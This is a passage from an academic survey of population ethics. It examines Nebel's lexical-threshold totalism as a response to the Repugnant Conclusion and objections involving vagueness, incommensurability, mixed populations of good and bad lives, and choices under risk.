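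On most theories of vagueness that keep classical logic, this premise is false and there is a last excellent life in the sequence, although it is vague which one. Nebel does not find it much harder to believe that some life is strongly noninferior to its neighbour. It can be vague which life this is, because the values of Δ and δ can be vague, and it can be vague whether someone is still able to love or accomplish anything. Philosophers who solve the sorites by changing the logic can apply the same solution here.

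Nebel argues that ordinary morality constantly gives great weight to vague conditions, though some philosophers think a moral theory shouldn't. For instance, it may be wrong to take one person's organs to save two others but obligatory to do so to save a million. An act may also be permissible only because someone gave consent that was just barely free and informed.

Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, partly agrees. Arguments of this kind differ formally from sorites arguments, but at least some of them arise from vagueness, which may often be the most natural diagnosis. According to Thornley, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) object in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* that if the ordering is complete but vague, some life is still strongly superior to a slightly worse one, and this is no easier to believe when we don't know which life it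 is.

Theron Pummer has criticised the comparison in two ways. In a 2018 paper cited by Nebel, Pummer argues that the reasons for thinking that no life is strongly noninferior to its neighbour also directly support the sorites-like premise, and that this premise leads to similar paradoxes without appealing to transitivity. In "Sorites on What Matters", a chapter in the same volume as Nebel's, Pummer argues that even if the two arguments share a form, they differ in content. Little depends on exactly where a heap ends, but here a tiny difference between two lives would make an enormous difference to their value. This is a good reason not to treat the puzzle as solved just because it resembles the sorites, but it doesn't show that such a break is impossible. Any totalist who avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has to accept one.

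Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks that vagueness isn't needed. Parfit's version of the sequence argument assumes that, for any population, there is some slight loss of well-being that a large enough increase in numbers can outweigh. It doesn't follow that repeated losses ever reach a mediocre life. Under Nebel's rule, for instance, we could lower the important score by one percent at a time and add enough people at each step to make up for it. The score would shrink forever without reaching zero. In a finite sequence from excellent to mediocre lives, the score must at some point drop to zero, and no increase in numbers can make up for that drop.

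The Repugnant Conclusion requires the stronger premise that there is a finite sequence in which larger numbers of people can make up for every loss in well-being. Broome shows that this premise is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion, and thinks it seems attractive only because people confuse it with the weaker one. The resulting view is consistent with a sharp and complete ordering of populations, so Broome concludes that neither vagueness nor incommensurability helps to explain why the Repugnant Conclusion is false.

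This explains why the argument is less compelling than it looks, but it helps a totalist less than it helps other philosophers. Broome doesn't assume separability, so the well-being level at which the losses flatten out can vary with the population and needn't mark any threshold in well-being. With separability, that level is the same however many excellent lives we start with. Every life above it is then strongly noninferior to every life at or below it, and if the ranking were complete, every life above it would be strongly superior. So a totalist still needs incommensurability to avoid strong superiority.

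### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley uses these results to pose a dilemma for all lexical views that keep separability and transitivity. If completeness holds, some life is better than any number of almost identical lives. If completeness fails, the incommensurability has to be radical, meaning that adding lives of the slightly worse kind can turn a worse population into an incommensurable one, but no number of them can make it better. With the middle and lower lives above, for example, one lower life is worse than one middle life, three are incommensurable with it, and no number is better.

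Familiar cases of incommensurability are different. Suppose one employment contract requires 40 hours a week and another requires 39 hours and 59 minutes. At the same salary, the shorter week is better. A raise could make the 40-hour contract incommensurable with the other, and a further raise would make it better. Thornley argues that lexical views therefore can't use familiar cases as precedents, especially since the two lives differ as little as the two contracts do.

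Thornley argues that the difficulty remains even if we deny that the two lives are close in value on the grounds that only one has important goods, since the lives may still differ by a single second of pain.

Rabinowicz has proposed a way incommensurability could persist however many lives we add. On this account, two things are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. It could then be permissible to prefer the better life to any number of the other lives, and also permissible to prefer the larger population. But Rabinowicz finds that this requires giving up Parfit's Simple View, which holds that each additional life worth living makes the world in one way better. A totalist can't give up that view, because each such life adds to the sum of well-being.

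Thornley argues that the dilemma does not favour standard totalism and other Archimedean views, on which enough lives worth living are better than any other population, because they face a parallel problem. On these views, any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. Thornley's sequence begins with a long, turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, and each later life adds one second of pain until the life is bad. By the same reasoning as before, some life in this sequence is strongly noninferior to the next. If completeness holds, a single extra second of pain turns a good life into a neutral or bad one, and one life without that second is better than any number of lives with it. Nebel makes the same point against standard totalism with a nanosecond of pleasure.

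Archimedeans could instead adopt a critical range, with lives near the border neither good, bad nor exactly neutral. But such views imply widespread incommensurability. Thornley's proof starts with a number of borderline lives, which are incommensurable with an empty world. Improving one of them slightly may end the incommensurability, but adding enough borderline lives to the other population restores it. Repeating these steps eventually makes the first population as good as we like, and a similar series makes it as bad as we like. A large enough number of borderline lives is therefore incommensurable with both the very good population and the very bad one.

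Baker, discussing bad lives, doubts that the two problems are parallel. It is plausible that no amount of something bad is better than any amount of something that isn't bad, and this principle explains the break at the border between them. No such principle explains a break between two lives that are both bad or, by the same reasoning, between two that are both good. Lexical totalists also face the Archimedean problem, since they too recognise good and bad lives. They have to accept a break between mediocre lives and lives nearly worth living, as standard totalists do, and further breaks above and below it. Thornley's parallel shows that giving up lexical views wouldn't remove the problem, though it would leave fewer breaks to explain.

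### If everything is comparable

All of these replies rely on incommensurability, and Nebel reports in a footnote to the chapter having come to seriously doubt that it is possible. The reasons are in "The Case for Comparability", written with Cian Dorr and Jake Zuehl, which argues that comparatives in ordinary language obey a general principle: if two things can both be ranked by how good, tall or clever they are, one of them is at least as good, tall or clever as the other. The main argument is that we need this principle to explain why certain everyday inferences seem obviously valid. For instance, if one film isn't as good as another, we conclude that the other is better. This wouldn't follow if the films could be incommensurable.

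They also think that the usual arguments for incommensurability are weaker than they seem. For instance, it could be vague which of the two Beatles albums is better. In that case, either one is better or they are equally good, but there is no clear answer as to which. Elson similarly argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) argues that there can be both, against Broome's earlier argument that vagueness in comparisons leaves no room for incommensurability. If Rabinowicz is right, showing that some comparisons are vague doesn't show that none are incommensurable.

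A lexical totalist could also reply that a theory of value needn't follow everyday speech. But totalism is a theory about which outcomes are *better*, so if the principle holds for that word, the totalist has to accept completeness or explain what other relation the theory is about.

Replacing incommensurability with vagueness wouldn't save Nebel's thresholds. Suppose it is vague whether one excellent life is better than a thousand mediocre ones. Each way of making the comparison precise gives a complete ordering, and if that ordering is also separable and transitive, Jensen's proof applies to it. If the thousand mediocre lives are at least as good as the one excellent life, then enough mediocre lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. Avoiding this on every precise version requires one excellent life to be better than any number of mediocre lives, which is the strong superiority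 the thresholds were meant to avoid.

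## Mixed populations and risky choices

The sequence argument compares good lives with other good lives. Most populations contain bad lives too, and Baker argues that lexical views go wrong when a population contains both. A population is good if it is better than nobody existing at all, and bad if it is worse. In Nebel's model, an empty population has a total of (0, 0), so a population is good if its total is greater than (0, 0).

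### Excellent lives alongside bad ones

Baker's main target is a view that gives special weight to excellent lives but not to horrible ones, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but accepts the negative version. If a view avoids the negative version too, the sequence argument also applies to bad lives. Somewhere between a long life of agony and one second of barely noticeable pain, ten billion lives of one kind would not be worse than a single life of the kind just before. Baker treats good and bad lives differently because he finds this even harder to believe than a break between two good lives.

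The argument then has four steps. Let eleven be the number of excellent lives that is enough.

1. Eleven excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre lives.
2. Mediocre lives can outweigh lives nearly worth living. However many of the latter there are, adding enough mediocre lives makes the whole population good.
3. Replace those mediocre lives with the eleven excellent ones. By separability this is an improvement, so eleven excellent lives and any number of lives nearly worth living form a good population.
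4. For any number of horrible lives, some number of lives nearly worth living is worse. Replace the lives nearly worth living in step 3 with the horrible ones. This is another improvement, so eleven excellent lives and any number of horrible lives form a good population.

Baker calls this the Repugnant Elitist Conclusion. Eleven wonderful lives and ten billion lives of torture would be better than an empty world.

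Nebel's model avoids it, because horrible lives score below zero on the important dimension and step 4 fails. Eleven excellent lives and twelve horrible ones sum to (−1, 0), which is worse than an empty world. Baker calls views that give special weight to both ends "Heavy Tails" and considers them the most plausible lexical views. But steps 1 to 3 still apply to them. In the running example, eleven excellent lives and n lives at (0, −1) sum to (11, −n). The gain over an empty world on the important dimension exceeds Δ, so the population is good however large n is. One excellent life and n lives at (0, −1) sum to (1, −n). This population is good up to n = 99 and incommensurable with an empty world from n = 100 onwards, but never bad. Baker thinks that one excellent life and ten trillion slightly bad ones would clearly be a bad population.

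A higher Δ would soften the first result, since it would take more excellent lives to make up for any number of slightly bad ones. It would not change the second result, because a population with a positive important total can never be worse than an empty one.

A totalist can't easily reject the first result and keep the reply to the Repugnant Conclusion, because the two judgements are equivalent if small goods and small bads cancel. Suppose a population of eleven excellent lives is better than one of a trillion mediocre lives. Separability implies that the first population is still better after a trillion lives at (0, −1) are added to both. The mediocre lives and the new lives cancel out to (0, 0), so eleven excellent lives and a trillion slightly bad ones are better than nothing.

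Baker considers the reply that one life nearly worth living, together with any number of mediocre lives, may be incommensurable with an empty world. Baker finds this ad hoc, because lexical totalists agree that every extra mediocre life makes the world better. The reply would block the result about a single excellent life, but a version of the other result would still hold. Eleven horrible lives are worse than any number of lives nearly worth living, and 22 excellent lives outweigh eleven horrible ones, so 22 excellent lives must outweigh any number of lives nearly worth living. The reply isn't available in Nebel's model anyway, because the model puts small pleasures and small pains on one scale, where two mediocre lives and one life at (0, −1) sum to (0, 1).

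Andreas Mogensen has suggested a case where the result might be welcome. A world with enough excellent human lives might seem good even if it also contained countless insects and fish whose lives were slightly bad. Baker doesn't share this intuition and suspects it rests on speciesism.

In the mirror-image case, a population of eleven horrible lives and any number of mediocre ones is bad, and a population of one horrible life and any number of mediocre ones is never good. Baker has no firm intuition about this but expects many readers to welcome it. If a horrible life has a value of −100 and a mediocre life a value of 1, standard totalism implies instead that ten billion horrible lives and slightly more than a trillion mediocre ones are better than an empty world. Nebel's verdict is easier to accept here, but standard totalism's is easier to accept when a few excellent lives accompany trillions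 of slightly bad ones.

One could also give special weight to horrible lives alone. Enough of them would then make any population bad, however many excellent lives it contained. Baker finds this view plausible at first. But the future will probably contain many horrible lives, so the view implies that a painless end to humanity would be better in expectation. Nebel's model does not generally imply this, because excellent lives can offset horrible ones.

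Moreno (2025), in *The (im)possibility of prudence*, defends a view of this kind for choices within a single life, treating the periods of a life like members of a population. Moreno first tries Nebel's rule, counting any period with a score between −50 and 50 as trivial. The rule then implies that, if Δ is below 50, a life with one period at 50 and all the others at 1 is better than an equally long life at 49 throughout. Moreno would set the thresholds to make these two lives incommensurable. The rule also implies that a short, very happy life can be better than an endless, decently happy one. Nebel wanted this result for oyster-like lives, but a life at 49 throughout is much better than an oyster's. Moreno instead keeps only one break, between unbearable suffering and everything else, and accepts the single-life version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Moreno argues that the objection about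 extinction doesn't apply as directly to choices about one's own life.

### Huemer's two charities

All these comparisons assume that we know which population will exist. Nebel regards risk as the most serious problem for lexical views. Huemer posed it in 2010 as an objection to Parfit's perfectionism, and Nebel adapts it to sums of well-being. We can give money to one of two charities. One is certain to bring small benefits to millions of people, such as lollipops or tiny tubes of anti-itch ointment. The other has some probability p of achieving an important good greater than Δ, such as freeing a number of enslaved children. If p is 1, we should support the second charity however many people the first would help. Huemer asks for which lower values of p this remains true, and considers three answers:

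- It is true for every p above zero. We should then give everything to organisations with a vanishingly small chance of freeing anyone.
- It is true only when p is 1. The priority of important goods then never affects a real decision, because nobody is ever certain of success.
- It is true above some risk threshold, and below it we should support the trivial charity if it helps enough people. But two important charities could each fall just short of the threshold and exceed it together. We should then not give to one, not give to the other, and yet give to both.

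Nebel calculates an expected value on each dimension by multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding the results. We then compare the expected totals by the lexical-threshold rule, and an act is permissible if no alternative has a greater expected total. Using pairs of numbers already handles risk better than treating excellent lives as infinitely valuable, which would give a one percent chance of an excellent life the same infinite expected value as a certain one. With pairs, a certain excellent life is (1, 0), while a one percent chance of an excellent life and a 99 percent chance of a mediocre one is (0.01, 0.99), which is clearly worse.

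Nebel calls the result the weak threshold view. Suppose the important charity has probability p of succeeding and would add 1,000 important units if it did. If p is above one percent, the expected gain exceeds 10 important units and we have to support it. If p is half a percent, the expected gain is 5 important units, and we may support the trivial charity instead if it would add at least 500 trivial units. Supporting the important charity is never wrong, however small p is.

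The two-charity puzzle becomes milder but doesn't disappear. Suppose charities A and B each need half of our money to add 8 expected important units, while charity C adds 5,000 trivial units for each half it receives. Supporting A and B gives (16, 0), which is better than the (0, 10,000) from giving everything to C. But giving half to A and half to C gives (8, 5,000), which is incommensurable with (16, 0) because an important gain of 8 outweighs only trivial losses below 800. The same is true of giving half to B and half to C, so the rule forbids only giving everything to C.

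Nebel describes such cases more strictly, saying that we ought to support both A and B, but that someone who has already wrongly decided against A does no further wrong by deciding against B. Similarly, if you promised two cookies to two children and have eaten one, eating the other may not be a further wrong. But if we can split the money, deciding against A isn't wrong as long as B gets its half.

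A closer analogy, which Nebel also draws, is Warren Quinn's case of a person who receives $10,000 for each negligible increase in pain. Accepting any one increase seems reasonable, but accepting enough of them is not. Similarly, someone who allocates half the money at a time could choose C over A, then C over B, and end up with the one forbidden result. This is odd, but it isn't the contradiction in Huemer's third case, because the rule never forbids giving to A or to B.

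### Very small probabilities

The weak threshold view may seem too permissive, since it lets us ignore any number of people for the sake of a one-in-a-trillion chance of an important good. Nebel answers that, in practice, small benefits to millions of people also have some chance of leading to important goods, perhaps a greater chance than a badly run art school has of producing a genius. We could also require each person to settle on a risk threshold but let different people choose different ones.

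Nebel's main reply is that very small probabilities cause trouble for everyone who maximises expected value. Suppose a demon lets us choose whether it tortures 10³⁰¹ people for their entire lives or flips a fair coin until it lands heads, up to n times. If heads first comes up on flip m, the demon tortures 2ᵐ people, and if heads never comes up, it tortures 2ⁿ⁺¹ people. The coin seems the better choice, since it leads to fewer victims unless it lands tails about a thousand times in a row. But each possible flip adds one person to the expected number of victims, and the chance of n tails adds two, for a total of n + 2. If n is large enough, maximising expected value requires us to have the 10³⁰¹ people tortured.

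Nebel adds that standard totalism may do even worse under risk, citing what Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2022), in *Population Ethics under Risk*, call the Risky Very Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose one option guarantees ten billion excellent lives at 100 points each. The other is a gamble with a 99 percent chance of ten billion horrible lives at −100 each and a one percent chance of more than 199 trillion mediocre lives at 1 point each. The gamble has the higher expected total. The same is true for any probability of the horrible lives below one, if there are enough mediocre lives.

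Nebel's rule avoids this conclusion because no number of mediocre lives can make up for the expected loss of important goods. But it doesn't avoid a similar gamble with a better prize. Suppose the gamble offers a 1 percent chance of two trillion excellent lives and a 99 percent chance of ten billion horrible ones. Its expected important total is 10.1 billion, compared with 10 billion for the certain excellent lives, so the rule ranks the gamble higher. Arrhenius and Stefánsson prove that, for values on a single scale, maximising expected value always requires taking some gamble of this kind if there is no upper limit to how good a population can be. Nebel's view still does better, but only in degree, because two trillion excellent lives are a more attractive prize than any number of mediocre ones.

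### A fair coin

The proposal fails in a simpler case, and problems with tiny probabilities don't explain this failure. Suppose we must choose between options F and G before someone flips a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 11 excellent lives | 1 mediocre life | (5.5, 0.5) |
| Option G | 1,000,000 mediocre lives | nobody | (0, 500,000) |

If the coin lands heads, F is better because eleven excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. If it lands tails, F is better because one mediocre life is better than no one existing. But F's expected lead in important well-being is only 5.5, which is below Δ and can outweigh only losses of less than 550 in trivial well-being. The expected totals are therefore incommensurable, and the weak threshold view allows us to choose G even though we know that F will turn out better.

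This violates State-Wise Dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one that might occur. Arrhenius and Stefánsson see no reason to reject the principle when only people's welfare and the probabilities matter. The violation occurs because a gain of eleven important units exceeds Δ but half of that gain does not. It is a problem for Nebel's treatment of risk but not for the ranking of populations that are certain to exist, which is correct for both heads and tails.

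Repairing the treatment of risk is difficult, though. Suppose we add State-Wise Dominance and continue to judge gambles on trivial goods alone by their expected value. A one percent chance of eleven excellent lives is then better than a one percent chance of 100 trillion mediocre lives, if nobody exists otherwise. The second gamble is as good as a trillion mediocre lives for certain. By transitivity, a one percent chance of eleven excellent lives is better than a trillion mediocre lives for certain. The same reasoning applies to any number of mediocre lives and any probability above zero, which brings back Huemer's first bad answer. Ignoring extremely small probabilities would rule out some of these cases, but not the one percent case. A lexical totalist who accepts State-Wise Dominance and transitivity must either evaluate gambles on trivial goods some other way or accept this result.

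### Risks to one person

In a note to the chapter, Nebel admits that the lexical-threshold view also violates a principle from an earlier paper, *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (Nebel 2019). In that paper, Nebel imagines a couple who can conceive only one possible child, Sally. A safe procedure guarantees her a mediocre life. A gamble gives her a tiny chance of an excellent life, and otherwise she never exists. A cushioned gamble gives her the same tiny chance of an even better life, and otherwise a mediocre life considerably worse than the one the safe procedure guarantees.

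The cushioned gamble seems better for Sally than the plain one, because it offers her either a better life or a life worth living instead of no life. The safe procedure seems better for her than the cushioned gamble if the chance of an excellent life is small enough, which is an instance of what Nebel calls minimal prudence. Together, the two judgements imply that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for Sally than a small enough chance of an excellent one.

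That conclusion isn't repugnant, but Nebel derives the Repugnant Conclusion from it. To keep the numbers small, suppose that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a one-in-three chance of an excellent life. One excellent life, Ann's, is just as good as a lottery that gives an excellent life to exactly one of Bob, Cat and Dan, each with a one-in-three chance. But a guaranteed mediocre life is better for each of them than that chance. Three mediocre lives are therefore better than the lottery, and so better than Ann's excellent life. If the chance is smaller, the same reasoning applies with more mediocre lives.

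The lexical-threshold view blocks this argument by rejecting minimal prudence. Any chance of an excellent life, even one in a googolplex, gives the cushioned gamble a positive expected important score, while the safe procedure scores zero. So the safe procedure can never be better. The two options are incommensurable, and Sally's parents may choose almost certain discomfort for her. In 2019 Nebel called minimal prudence "beyond serious doubt" and rejected a one-person version of Parfit's perfectionism as absurd because it ranks such gambles above the safe option. The lexical-threshold view is less extreme because it only permits them, but it also violates minimal prudence.

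Petra Kosonen argues in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* (2021) that many views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion should treat very small probabilities as zero. This blocks Nebel's argument at a different step. In a lottery with enough participants, each person's chance of winning may be small enough to ignore, even though someone is certain to win. What is better for each participant then need not be better overall. This would let a lexical totalist keep minimal prudence, but it wouldn't help with the fair coin.

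Nebel considered the least plausible premise to be the claim that the cushioned gamble is better for Sally than the plain one. Rejecting that premise may not be enough, because Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, gives an argument from one person's prospects that doesn't use it.

### Thornley's theorem

Lexical views escape Arrhenius's sixth theorem because they can deny that a loss of important goods divides into slight losses. In 2021, Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, divided the *risk* of the loss instead. The theorem shows that no transitive ranking of risky prospects satisfies five conditions:

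- Egalitarian Dominance, as in Arrhenius's theorems.
- Weak Non-Sadism: for some number of lives at some negative level, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
- Weak Quality Addition: for some number of horrible lives, adding enough excellent lives to a population is at least as good as adding the horrible lives together with any number of mediocre ones.
- Risky General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough people from mediocre to excellent lives makes up for some small increase in the risk that one person falls to the next level down.
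- Risky Non-Elitism: raising enough worse-off people to the level that one better-off person might fall to makes up for some small increase in the risk of that fall.

The increase in risk can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley calculates that a coin with this chance of heads, flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would still have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of ever landing heads. But repeating the increase 10¹⁰⁰ times makes the fall certain. By transitivity, raising the well-being of enough other people would make up for a certain fall, and the contradiction in the original theorem returns.

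Applied to expected totals, Nebel's rule satisfies the first four conditions but violates Risky Non-Elitism. Suppose a person with an excellent life at (1, 0) faces an extra 10⁻¹⁰⁰ risk of falling to (0, 2), and in return a trillion people rise from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The expected important total falls by 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the new prospect is not at least as good as the old one, and adding more beneficiaries would not change this. A lexical totalist could reasonably say that no amount of mild pleasure makes up for the certain loss of someone's autonomy, but this is much harder to say about a risk that will almost certainly never materialise. Because the two prospects are incommensurable, the rule permits us either to take the risk or to refuse it and leave a trillion people with half the pleasure they could have had.
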